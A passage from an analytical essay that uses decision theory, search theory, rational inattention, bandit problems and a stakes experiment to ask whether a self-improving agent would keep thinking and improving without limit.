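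How much weight this deserves depends on how one measures information. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) shows that the returns never increase under one natural measure, while under another they almost always increase over some range. Suppose the agent with the dial could get a chance of learning the right setting for certain. A 1% chance would be worth 0.25 units and a 2% chance would be worth 0.5, so the returns would be constant. The returns an agent faces depend on the form in which it can actually acquire information, or the steps in which it can actually think.

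Those steps often add uneven amounts of value. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds repeated stretches of increasing returns, each beginning where new information changes what the agent does. If the agent with the boxes had to order all its signals in one batch and follow the majority, the first would add 30 units, the second nothing, the third 9.6, the fourth nothing and the fifth about 4.6. An agent that gained nothing from one step of thinking would therefore be wrong to infer that it would gain nothing from the next.

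### Deciding how long to decide

To know whether more thinking is worth the effort, an agent has to estimate what the thinking would achieve. Making that estimate also takes thought, and the agent might wonder how much thought to give it. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls the original problem P and the problem of how much effort to spend on it F(P). Solving F(P) takes effort too, which raises a further problem, F(F(P)), and so on without end.

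L. J. Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

In practice, people always stop somewhere, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the task as explaining what would make stopping rational. Conlisk advises economists to study the original problem, P, and the problem of how to decide it, F(P), and to ignore the higher levels, which seem to him too convoluted to describe what anyone does. In his model, an agent starts from a rule of thumb that takes no effort to apply, and it can then work to bring its decision closer to the perfect one. It should continue until the expected gain from a little more effort only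 equals the cost of that effort.

Conlisk admits that F(P) is often harder than P, so it isn't clear why an agent that can't solve P should be able to solve F(P). An agent might learn the right amount of effort by trial and error, but only if it faced a long series of similar problems that all called for the same amount. In other cases, he defends the approach as a convenient compromise. He also quotes the economist Leif Johansen: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

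Working out when to stop can take considerable time. In the example of the untried action, Hay and colleagues can calculate the best plan exactly, but the time this takes grows with 1/c², where c is what the agent gives up for each trial. If c falls to a tenth of its value, the agent should run up to roughly ten times as many trials, and working out the best plan takes about a hundred times as long. They suggest doing the full calculation when c is high or the decision is critical.

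The regress looks less serious when we consider that less is usually at stake in deciding how to think than in the decision itself. An agent that buys a second signal and, if necessary, a third expects to end up with about 82.6 units. The best possible plan gives it 85.3. So it can gain at most 2.7 units by reflecting on how many signals to buy, and still less by reflecting on how long to reflect. If each round of reflection uses up 3 units, it should use the plan it has.

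This supports Conlisk's advice but doesn't fully remove the problem. To be sure that only 2.7 units were at stake, the agent would have to work out the best plan, which is the calculation it hoped to avoid. Otherwise it has to rely on a rough estimate, which could be wrong.

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives the most thorough reply to the charge that the approach is incoherent. In its example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent could try to work out the answer on a computer. If it isn't sure how, it could buy a book of algorithms. If it isn't sure which book, it could look into that too.

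Lipman proves that, provided no single computation can reveal too much at once, there is a list of options that contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Even after infinitely many rounds of additions, the list may be incomplete and need further rounds. It can still lack a plan to think about the boxes, then about how to think about them, and so on through all the levels, because that plan doesn't belong to any one level. The economist builds the list, and the agent just takes whichever option on it seems best.

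So an agent with limited reasoning can, without contradiction, choose the best way to use it, as long as "best" means best as far as the agent can tell. Lipman acknowledges that his proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and that it takes the agent's view of its options as given, even though that view may be badly mistaken. No procedure on the list can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure, so the agent never becomes certain of everything. An agent that hugely overrates the benefits of thinking could satisfy Lipman's model and still think for far too long. Conlisk, who knew of the proof, saw no reason to expect the end point of such a sequence to describe any real decision maker.

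Some computer scientists have treated this as an engineering problem. Eric Horvitz's thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes a program called Protos that monitored its own progress and identified the best time to stop computing and act. He found that it can be worth using some of a program's limited resources to reason about how to solve a problem. Russell and Wefald's book offers another approach, which a student summary on CogSci Summaries describes as "bounded optimality". The aim is to build the program whose behaviour best serves its goal on the available machine. Such a program can follow a simple stopping rule without evaluating it, because its designer has already done so. But an agent that rewrites itself is partly its own designer, so it has to evaluate the rule itself.

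### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that applies a stopping rule to its own code. The machine starts with one program for dealing with the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its software, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that accounts for the computing resources it uses, including those used by the proof search.

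The search program proposes changes to the machine's code and tries to prove that making a change now would have higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. If it succeeds, and there is still time to act on the proof, the machine makes the change. The program only has to prove which expected utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of a routine would save much more time than the rewrite takes. The machine can also make a risky change if the program proves that the odds are good enough.

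To pass this test, a change must beat both the machine's present code and everything the machine could expect to gain from further search, because a machine that leaves its code alone goes on searching and might find something better. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, because the machine wouldn't have made it if waiting for a better one had been worth more. Unlike the agent that refuses a second signal, the machine takes later steps into account.

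He also presents this as an answer to the regress. The machine has no separate level at which it decides how long to search, because the search program is part of the code it can rewrite and the time spent searching already counts against utility. A proof that one change is good also covers its effects on all later changes. But the machine is optimal only relative to the search program it starts with, so the regress ends with the designer's choice of that program.

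The starting program can be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's version tries out methods of proof and gives more time to shorter ones. Suppose a useful method is 20 instructions long, each chosen from 10 possibilities. The search could then take on the order of 10^20 times as long as the method needs. Even if the method needed only one step, the search could take more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. The machine can improve the search program too, but only after proving that the change is an improvement.

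There are also good changes that a Gödel machine will never make. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and with limited time and memory many others will be out of reach. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. The same limit applies to the decision to stop searching. An agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule acts unless another computation seems worth the time. A Gödel machine keeps searching until it can prove that some change, possibly stopping, is worth more than searching further. If it can't find that proof, it may go on long after an agent that didn't need proof would have stopped.

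The machine may give up a great deal of thinking when it can find the proof. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best action is to press a lever repeatedly. The machine's starting program has a long set-up phase that earns nothing, and a short proof may be enough to show that it should break off the set-up and start pressing. *2006* (2007), his brief history of artificial intelligence, adds that even a change that destroys the search program can be optimal. After such a change, the machine would have improved itself once, on the basis of a proof, and would have no program to search for another improvement.

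## How much more thinking higher stakes justify

A defender of the pursuit claim can accept that thinking takes time and resources but reply that this hardly matters when enough depends on the decision. An hour of planning may be too long for choosing a sandwich, but it is worthwhile if it stops someone from building a dam in the wrong place. Bostrom's agent that could become the first superintelligence is the extreme case, because a mistake might lose it nearly everything it could ever want. For such an agent, even a tiny gain in accuracy would seem to be worth whatever time and resources it was likely to take.

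This reply is certainly right that high enough stakes would justify any upgrade that makes the right decision more likely, however small the gain and however many resources it uses. Suppose an upgrade uses 1,000 units of resources and would raise an agent's chance of making the right decision by one percentage point. The agent should refuse it if 50,000 units depend on the decision, and accept it if 200,000 do. But no agent can be right more than 100% of the time, so each gain in accuracy leaves less room for further gains. How much thinking high stakes justify depends on how quickly those gains shrink.

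The upper limit that Hay and colleagues proved rises in proportion to the stakes, but the agent may want to think far less than the limit allows. Let S be the stakes and c the cost of one unit of thinking, such as a signal, a measurement or a look at one more option. Matějka and McKay point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect on the agent as dividing the cost of information by it. Only the ratio S/c matters, so what economists have proved about very low information costs also holds for very high stakes.

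The reply holds only if the cost of thinking rises more slowly than the stakes. Suppose an agent owns a thousand paperclip factories and has to halt them all while it plans a better process. The process is worth a thousand times as much as it would be to an agent with one factory, but each hour of delay also loses a thousand times as much production, so both agents should plan for the same length of time. The condition is plausible for the electricity a computer uses, but less so for delay.

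### Choosing between a few possibilities

The agent with the two boxes is choosing between only two hypotheses. Suppose it has to order all its signals at once, each right 80% of the time. The more it orders, the less likely the majority is to be wrong. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) shows how fast the loss from such mistakes shrinks. When the number of signals is large, each extra one multiplies the loss by roughly ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the signals look under the two hypotheses. Here, ρ = 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8.

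If the chance of a mistake after n signals is roughly ρⁿ, the agent can expect to lose S × ρⁿ. One more signal would save it S × ρⁿ × (1 − ρ), so it should go on adding signals until

S × ρⁿ × (1 − ρ) = c

Solving for n gives

n = log(S/c) / log(1/ρ) + a constant

The number of signals, n, depends on the logarithm of the stakes, so multiplying the stakes only adds to n. A thousandfold rise in the stakes adds about log(1,000) / log(1.25), or 31 signals. The full formula has another correction, which grows even more slowly.

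The theorem doesn't cover signals whose evidence always comes in steps of the same size, as it does here, but one can find the best number of signals by counting the cases directly. At 3 units a signal, an agent should order 3 signals for a prize of 100, 29 for a prize of 100,000, and 59 for a prize of 100 million.

An agent that buys signals one at a time needs even fewer. With a prize of 100, the best plan takes 2.9 signals on average and costs nearly 9% of the prize. With a prize of 100,000, the agent should keep buying until one box is ahead by seven signals. That takes 11.7 signals on average, and the agent then picks the right box more than 99.99% of the time. It spends about 35 units, or 0.035% of the prize.

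Moscarini and Smith also found that when information is cheap, an agent buys less of it if its quality is higher. If each signal were right 90% of the time, ρ would be 0.6 and a thousandfold rise in the stakes would add only 13 or 14 signals. An agent that learns to get more out of each piece of evidence may therefore seek less of it. The pattern also holds with more hypotheses, provided that the numbers of hypotheses and available actions are finite. The two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart then determine ρ, regardless of what the agent wants or initially believed.

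All this applies when S is much larger than c. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) covers the whole range of prices, treating information as something the agent can buy in any amount. Radner and Stiglitz's result, that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing, holds in this model too. As the price rises, the agent buys less, until at some price it suddenly stops buying. The paper puts the minimum cost of information at more than 2.5% of the stakes on average. This figure presumably describes an agent that is only just willing to buy, since the total cost shrinks towards zero at low prices.

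Rising stakes therefore have their largest effect at this threshold, where they can turn an agent that doesn't think at all into one that thinks a good deal. After that, even an enormous increase in stakes adds little further thinking.

### Estimating a quantity

If the answer can be any number, there may be no hardest pair of hypotheses to tell apart, because for any two candidates, another two are closer together. An agent setting a dial might quickly learn that the right setting is nearer 7 than 3, but take much longer to learn whether it is nearer 7.01 or 7.02.

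Suppose the agent takes n independent measurements and sets the dial to their average. The expected squared error of an average falls in proportion to 1/n. If S is what the agent would expect to lose by relying on a single measurement, and its loss is proportional to the squared error, then its total loss, including the cost of measuring, is

S/n + c × n

One more measurement reduces the first term by about S/n² and adds c to the second. The two are equal when

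n = √(S/c)

A thousandfold rise in the stakes multiplies the best number of measurements by about 32. If S is 100 times c, the agent should take 10 measurements. It then loses 10% of S to measuring and expects to lose another 10% to the remaining error. If S is 100,000 times c, it should take 316 measurements, and each of these losses falls to about 0.3% of S.

Moscarini and Smith hoped their logarithm would serve as a benchmark in applied work, and thought it ruled out formulas in which a 1% fall in price always raises demand by the same percentage. The square root is such a formula, since a 1% fall in c always raises n by about half a percent. Their theorem doesn't apply here because they assumed finitely many states and actions, and the dial has infinitely many settings.

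### Searching for the best option

An agent may instead be looking for the best of many options, such as designs for a machine, when it has to pay to find out how good each one is. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, tells this as a story about Pandora, who can open as many boxes as she likes, at a price for each, and then keeps the best prize she has found. He gives each box a reservation price z. If Pandora already had a prize worth exactly z, it would make no difference to her whether she opened the box or stopped. If there is no delay, z satisfies

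c = (chance of a prize above z) × (average amount by which such a prize exceeds z)

Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she has a prize worth more than the reservation price of every remaining box. The possible prizes in a box that fall below its reservation price, z, don't affect its place in this order, because the reason to open a box now is that it might hold a prize good enough to end the search.

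So she should often try long shots first. In Weitzman's example, a firm looking for a cheaper way to make a product has two technologies to try. The first costs less to develop, takes half as long and saves more on average. The firm should still start with the second, because it has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, while the first can save at most 100.

If Pandora has an endless supply of identical boxes, they all have the same z, and she opens them until she finds a prize greater than z. On average, she opens 1/p boxes, where p is the chance that a box's prize is greater than z. How this number changes with the stakes depends on how the prizes are distributed.

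If an agent is looking for one particular thing, higher stakes may hardly change how much it searches. Suppose opening a box costs 1 unit and each box has a 1% chance of containing the thing. The agent should search if the thing is worth more than 100 units. It will then open 100 boxes on average, whether the thing is worth 200 units or 200,000.

If every quality between 0 and S is equally likely, a prize that beats z does so on average by half the distance from z to S. If P is the chance of beating z, this average excess is P × S/2, so c = P² × S/2, and Pandora expects to open √(S/(2c)) boxes. A thousandfold rise in the stakes again multiplies the search by about 32. She soon finds a prize close to the maximum, and further search can then add little.

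The third problem has no maximum. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with mean S, in which better options become steadily rarer but any quality is possible. This distribution has the convenient property that prizes above z exceed it by S on average, however high z is. The equation becomes c = P × S, so P = c/S, and the expected number of boxes is

S/c

A thousandfold rise in the stakes now calls for a thousand times as much searching. Pandora's total cost is c × S/c, or S. Her reservation price is S × log(S/c), and her prize is worth S more than that on average. If S is 100 times c, the prize is worth about 5.6 × S, so she spends about 18% of its value on finding it.

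In the fourth problem, very good options are less rare. Suppose the worst option is worth S and the chance of finding one worth more than x is (S/x)². Doubling x makes success four times less likely. Statisticians call this a power-law tail with exponent 2. Prizes above z now exceed it by z on average, so the better the prize Pandora already has, the more she would gain by beating it. The equation is c = (S/z)² × z, which makes her reservation price S²/c and her chance of beating it (c/S)². She therefore expects to open

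(S/c)²

boxes. A thousandfold rise in the stakes makes her search a million times as long. The search costs c × (S/c)² = S²/c on average, and the prize she finds is worth twice that, so she spends half of its gross value on finding it, however high the stakes are.

The share is 1 divided by the exponent, so an exponent of 3 would make it a third. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average gain from another box is infinite, so Pandora has no reservation price and should never stop. The no-limit claim is then true of a single decision, but only if there is no upper limit on how much utility the agent can gain.

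The first two problems behave very differently from the last two. In the table below, the share is the amount spent on thinking, divided by S in the first two rows and, in the last two, by the value of the option found.

| Problem | Steps if S/c is 1,000 | Steps if S/c is 1,000,000 | Share spent on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, signals bought one at a time | 8.3 | 16.7 | falls from 0.8% to 0.002% |
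| Estimating a quantity | 32 | 1,000 | falls from 3.2% to 0.1% |
| Search, exponential quality | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | falls from 13% to 7% |
| Search, power law with exponent 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | stays at 50% |

In the first two problems, the defender is right that high stakes lead an agent to think until its accuracy is almost perfect. But this takes resources worth only a vanishingly small share of what is at stake, and the agent then has good reason to stop and act. Thinking takes up a large part of the agent's resources only if the search is open-ended, with always a realistic prospect of finding something much better.

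A small share of the stakes can still be a large amount. If S were 10²⁴ times c, the agent with the dial would take a trillion measurements, which would cost only a trillionth of the stakes. To anyone else who needed the same computers, the agent would seem to have an insatiable appetite for information. For the same stakes, the agent with the two boxes would take about 67 signals.

Whether a search is open-ended depends partly on the agent's goal. The agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can't face the fourth problem, because no design can be worth more to it than being certain of having them. An agent that wants as many as possible could face it, if some designs are thousands of times better than others. Suppose the value of a design is capped at 50 × S, which is 50 times the value of the worst design, and any design that would have been worth more is worth exactly that. Pandora would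 then never expect to open more than 2,500 boxes, even if opening them cost almost nothing.

It is also generous to assume an endless supply of identical boxes. Weitzman notes that when the boxes differ, Pandora opens the most promising first, so she has less and less reason to continue. His model leaves out, among other things, what one box might reveal about the rest, opening several at once, and deadlines. A deadline would cut a long search short, but an agent that learned from each failed design might have more reason to go on. We can't tell which of these problems a self-improving agent faces without knowing how the quality of real designs varies, particularly among the very best.

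### Paying for the uncertainty that information removes

The square root in the second problem arises because the agent can only repeat the same noisy measurement. In models of rational inattention, a branch of economics that began with the work of Christopher Sims, the agent can choose what to ask. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose observations can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telegraph line that can carry only so many letters a minute.

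Matějka and McKay let the agent process as much information as it likes, at a price for each unit of uncertainty removed. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a list of possibilities with probabilities P is

H = −Σ P × log P

An agent that thinks two boxes equally likely to hold the prize has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If it knew where the prize was, its entropy would be 0. Suppose it pays c per unit and chooses to be right with probability q. Its expected prize minus the cost of the information is

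S × q − c × [log 2 + q × log q + (1 − q) × log(1 − q)]

This is highest when log(q / (1 − q)) = S/c, which gives

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−S/c))

If S equals c, the agent will be right 73% of the time and use about 0.11c on thinking. If S is 5 times c, it will be right 99.3% of the time and use about 0.65c. If S is 10 times c, it will be right 99.995% of the time and use about 0.69c. It can never use more than c × log 2, or about 0.69c, because that much thinking removes all its uncertainty.

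Matějka and McKay motivate this cost function by imagining an agent that asks yes-or-no questions, each at a cost. One question is enough to find out which of two boxes holds the prize. With a million equally likely boxes, about 20 questions would do, and the ceiling on the total cost would be 13.8c. High stakes can't make such an agent think at great length about a choice from a finite list, because relatively few questions are enough for complete certainty.

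Estimating a quantity has no such ceiling, because no finite number of questions can determine it exactly. But spending grows much more slowly than with repeated measurements. If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve with variance v, its entropy is ½ log v plus a constant. Its loss is S × v, and it should reduce v to c/(2S). A thousandfold rise in the stakes makes the best variance a thousand times smaller, which adds ½c × log(1,000), or about 3.5c, to the agent's spending. An agent limited to repeating one measurement would have to multiply its spending by 32. So an agent that can ask better questions can spend much less on thinking, even when the stakes are high.

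In Sims's version, the agent has a fixed capacity, so if it is already using all of it on a decision, raising the stakes won't make it more accurate. But higher stakes would make a larger capacity more valuable to the agent, and acquiring one would be cognitive self-improvement in the ordinary sense. This seems to me the best version of the reply from high stakes, because it explains why an agent would want a better mind as well as more time to think. The value of the extra capacity is still limited. If one yes-or-no question would settle the decision, an agent that can already answer it gains nothing from being able to answer two.

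The exact percentages depend on measuring the cost of information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures lead to other patterns of choice. Engh (2026) extends the main results beyond the finite lists of actions that Matějka and McKay assumed. A more awkward problem is that people don't always behave as the entropy model predicts. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* lists "low responsiveness to incentives" among the known departures.

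### Whether people reason better when more is at stake

Economists have often dismissed experiments on human error by saying that people would do better if more money were at stake. The economist Richard Thaler summed this up in 1986 as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and noted that the claim was testable. For *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested it with 1,236 college students in Nairobi in 2019.

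Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind for a possible bonus. The researchers randomly set the bonus at either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers tried to make the offer believable, and about two-thirds of the students later remembered the exact amount.

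The questions came from well-known studies of four types of error:

- In the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but the answer is 5.
- In the base-rate problems, students had to work out, for example, how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive scan, given that only 1% of women her age have it. The answer is about 8%, and most people guess far higher.
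- In the Wason selection task, students had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with an even number is green on the back.
- In the anchoring task, students compared an unknown quantity with an arbitrary number before estimating it.

The base-rate and Wason problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. For every task except anchoring, the table shows how often students were right with the smaller bonus and how accuracy and time changed with the larger bonus.

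| Task | Correct with the smaller bonus | Change in accuracy with the larger bonus | Extra time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | +9.9 points | 35% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 points | 47% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 points | 52% |
| Wason, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points | 30% |
| Wason, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 points | 28% |

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, students took 24% longer, but the arbitrary number influenced them as much as before. The results rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points in the abstract problems, but a gain of 14 to 18 points in the intuitive ones would still be consistent with the data.

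Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%. They were right that the errors wouldn't disappear, but they overestimated the bonus's effect.

The students spent more time on the questions when the stakes were higher, but for most tasks the extra time didn't help much. Across the tasks, an additional minute was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. Enke and colleagues suggest that these problems require the right way of looking at them more than effort. Cognitive reflection is the exception because a student who stops to check the obvious answer can easily see that it is wrong.

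The two-box models assume that every new signal brings independent evidence, but thinking longer with the wrong method doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone wired the device backwards, so its signals are wrong 80% of the time. However many signals the agent buys, following the majority will lead it to the wrong box about 10% of the time. With a prize of 100,000, it should pay almost 10,000 to have the device inspected and corrected, but hardly anything for a hundredth signal. In this case, high stakes make a better method far more valuable but give the agent almost no reason to think longer with the old one.

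To see this, the agent has to suspect that something is wrong. The students rated their confidence in their answers to the Wason tasks at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of their answers to the abstract version were wrong. Their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Someone who is nearly sure of being right sees little to gain from further thought, even with a month's income at stake. Enke and colleagues mention overconfidence as one possible explanation for the results. Another is that the students partly realised more effort wouldn't help.

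Enke and colleagues think their results cast doubt on theories that explain such errors as a sensible way to save effort. That seems fair for the abstract problems, because people who were sensibly saving effort should have done noticeably better when the reward rose a hundredfold. The experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that high stakes lead agents to improve their minds, because the students learned about the bonus just before the questions and could only think harder with the skills they already had. Someone who knew a week in advance that a month's income depended on base rates could have spent an evening learning to calculate with them, and could have used that skill again on later problems.

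## What a long horizon adds

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement depends on the improvement lasting, so it is stronger when the agent has longer to benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement takes 100 units of resources once and adds 0.01 units in every later period. The agent recovers the 100 units after 10,000 periods, so it should accept the improvement only if it has more periods than that left.

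An agent may also care less about later periods than earlier ones. Its discount factor γ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, so it multiplies a benefit t periods away by γᵗ. To such an agent, an endless stream of 0.01 units is worth

0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − γ)

This is more than 100 only if γ is above 0.9999. Whether that takes much patience depends on the length of a period. If a period is a day, the agent has to value next year at about 96% of this year, which many people do. If a period is a second, an agent with a γ of 0.9999 cares almost nothing about tomorrow. The discount factor can also represent danger, because a perfectly patient agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of destruction in each period should make the same choices as one with a discount factor of 0.9999.

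A long horizon doesn't help if the improvement stops being useful too soon. Learning a bus timetable is useful only until the timetable changes. If the improvement above became useless after 5,000 periods, it would return only 50 of the 100 units it required, however long the agent lived.

### How many improvements a long future pays for

Now suppose the agent can buy successive improvements for 100 units each, but each adds half as much per period as the one before. With a million periods ahead, the first is worth 10,000 units, the seventh about 156 and the eighth about 78, so the agent should buy seven. If the returns shrink more slowly, so that the k-th improvement adds 1/k as much as the first, the hundredth just breaks even.

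| Periods ahead | Improvements worth buying if each adds half as much as the last | Improvements worth buying if the k-th adds 1/k as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 17 | 100,000 |

In the first case, a future a thousand times longer makes only ten more improvements worthwhile, the same slow growth that higher stakes produced when an agent was choosing between two boxes. In the second, it makes a thousand times as many worthwhile. In both cases, the agent still reaches a point where further improvement isn't worthwhile.

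Even an agent whose improvements never get smaller should eventually stop making them. Suppose it produces 1 unit per period, and each improvement takes 100 periods of its time and adds 0.01 units to its output per period. With a million periods ahead, its best plan is to spend almost half of them making 4,950 improvements and the rest producing 50.5 units per period. This yields about 25.5 million units, compared with one million if it had never improved. The next improvement would add as much output per period as the first, but the agent would have only about half as many periods left in which to benefit. It would also give up about fifty times as much output while making the improvement, because the earlier ones have made its time more productive.

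Only an agent with an endless future and no discounting always has a reason to make another improvement, because the gains from any lasting improvement will eventually exceed the one-time loss from making it. But if the agent always made one more improvement before starting work, it would never produce anything, so it has to mix improving with producing.

### Learning that stops for good

An agent that discounts the future may stop learning while it is still wrong, even if it will live forever. Economists found this by studying a shop that doesn't know how much its customers will pay. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* that the shop's problem is often like that of a gambler choosing between two slot machine arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out. Pulling an arm can earn the gambler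 money, but it gives information only about that arm. Rothschild found that a seller who prices optimally may never discover which price is best.

Suppose a shop's usual price earns it exactly 0.5 units a day. A new price would earn either 1 unit or nothing each day. It would earn the unit on 80% of days if demand is strong and on 20% if demand is weak. The shop thinks strong and weak demand are equally likely, and its discount factor is 0.99 per day. Its best plan is to charge the new price until days with no earnings outnumber days with earnings by three, and then return to the usual price forever.

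If demand is strong, there is a 1 in 64 chance that bad days will at some point outnumber good days by three. The shop then abandons the better price for good. By that time it is about 98.5% sure that demand is weak. One more day at the new price would lose it 0.29 units on average. Knowing for certain whether demand is strong would be worth 0.46 units, but one day's sales can't provide that certainty.

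A more patient shop makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it should give up on a price only when bad days outnumber good ones by seven, and the chance of abandoning a good price falls to about 1 in 16,000. With a factor of 0.9, it should give up when the difference is two, and the chance is 1 in 16. At any factor below 1, some chance of permanent error remains.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much more general version of the problem. Their agent controls a process over an infinite future, discounts later rewards, and can give up reward now to gain information. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs eventually settle down, but the best strategy leads them to the truth only in some problems.

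The result damages the idea of an ever-curious agent less than it first appears to. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that an agent can always learn everything its observations could reveal while following a strategy as close as one likes to the best. The shop, for example, could return to its usual price but try the new one again every thousand days. It would discount the first retest to a weight of about 0.00004, and all the retests together would lower the value of its plan by at most about 0.00001 units. Yet they would eventually show it which price was better. So a discounting agent that stays wrong forever gains almost nothing by not testing, and even the slightest liking for knowledge in itself would keep it testing. Easley and Kiefer also found that other strategies just as close to the best behave very differently in the long run, so if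 we know only that an agent does nearly as well as possible, we can't predict whether it will keep learning.

Other agents can make learning even harder. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the customer knows that the seller is experimenting and may refuse a price to get a lower one later. A refusal is then weaker evidence of what the customer would pay, and the seller often does best to set prices that reveal nothing useful. A longer future makes this worse in one respect, because the customer has more to gain by misleading the seller.

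### Learning that never stops

The permanent error comes from discounting. Under the Gittins index rule, a well-known method of choosing between arms, the agent scores each arm by its rewards so far and by what another pull might reveal, then picks the arm with the highest score. The rule can lead to incomplete learning when the agent discounts, but F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that it leads to complete learning when the agent doesn't. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the general claim that the rule leads to incomplete learning among the myths about bandit problems.

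How much testing does a perfectly patient agent need to do? Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, gave a precise answer. They had in mind doctors who must choose between treatments of unknown quality for a long line of patients, which they called a more worthy setting than a slot machine. They measured a method by its regret, the difference between what the agent would have earned by choosing the best option every time and what it can expect to earn with the method:

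regret after n choices = n × μ* − E[total reward]

where μ* is the average reward from the best option. They then considered any method that does well whatever the truth turns out to be, in the sense that its regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of n, such as √n or the tenth root of n. They proved that such a method must try each inferior option about

log(n) / I

times or more. I is a number that measures how quickly trials of the inferior option would show that it isn't the best. If the inferior option succeeds with probability θ and the best with probability θ*, then

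I = θ × log(θ/θ*) + (1 − θ) × log((1 − θ)/(1 − θ*))

If one treatment cures 50% of patients and the other 60%, I is about 0.02, and the doctors must give the worse treatment about 49 × log(n) times. That comes to roughly 680 of the first million patients and 1,015 of the first billion. They never stop testing, but the share of patients who receive the worse treatment falls from 0.07% to 0.0001%. (The formula becomes exact only as n grows without limit.)

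The proof uses a second possible world, in which the treatment that looks worse is slightly better. In that world, a method that does well in every world would have to use that treatment almost all the time. So the doctors must collect enough evidence to tell the two worlds apart, and the more patients they still have to treat, the surer they need to be. Each trial multiplies the odds of one world against the other by a roughly constant factor, so the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the number of patients.

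Lai and Robbins also described a method that achieves the lower bound. For each option, it keeps an optimistic estimate that the option's true average is unlikely to exceed. It tries an apparently inferior option whenever that option's estimate is at least as high as the current leader's average. The longer an option goes untried, the more the method raises its estimate, so every option gets another turn. An earlier, simpler method of Robbins's schedules tests of each of two options in advance, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise uses whichever has the better record. If one option's tests were scheduled for the square-numbered periods (1, 4, 9 and so on), the agent would make a thousand of them in a million periods.

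Lai and Robbins asked how well a method does in each possible world, rather than which method is best by an agent's own beliefs. But over a long future, the two questions have similar answers. Lai showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that simple rules of this kind are also close to the best for an agent that averages over its uncertainty.

An agent that follows one of these methods indefinitely satisfies the no-limit claim, because further testing never stops being worthwhile. But it would hardly look like a mind bent on endless self-improvement, since it spends almost all its time doing what already works. The shrinking share of testing depends on the options staying the same. If the treatments changed, or if researchers kept inventing new ones, old evidence would lose its value and the agent might have to test at a steady rate.

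### Longer goals and better models of the world

A longer horizon gives an agent more time to benefit from what it learns, and a long goal may also require more knowledge in the first place. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

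They describe a goal as a sequence of sub-goals, and call the number of sub-goals its depth. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine by completing many steps in order, or else find an engineer and report the fault. They assume that the agent can pursue any goal of depth up to n, and that it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that a given action leads to a given state, then one can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

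√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent. The error is then at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of up to 10,001 steps.

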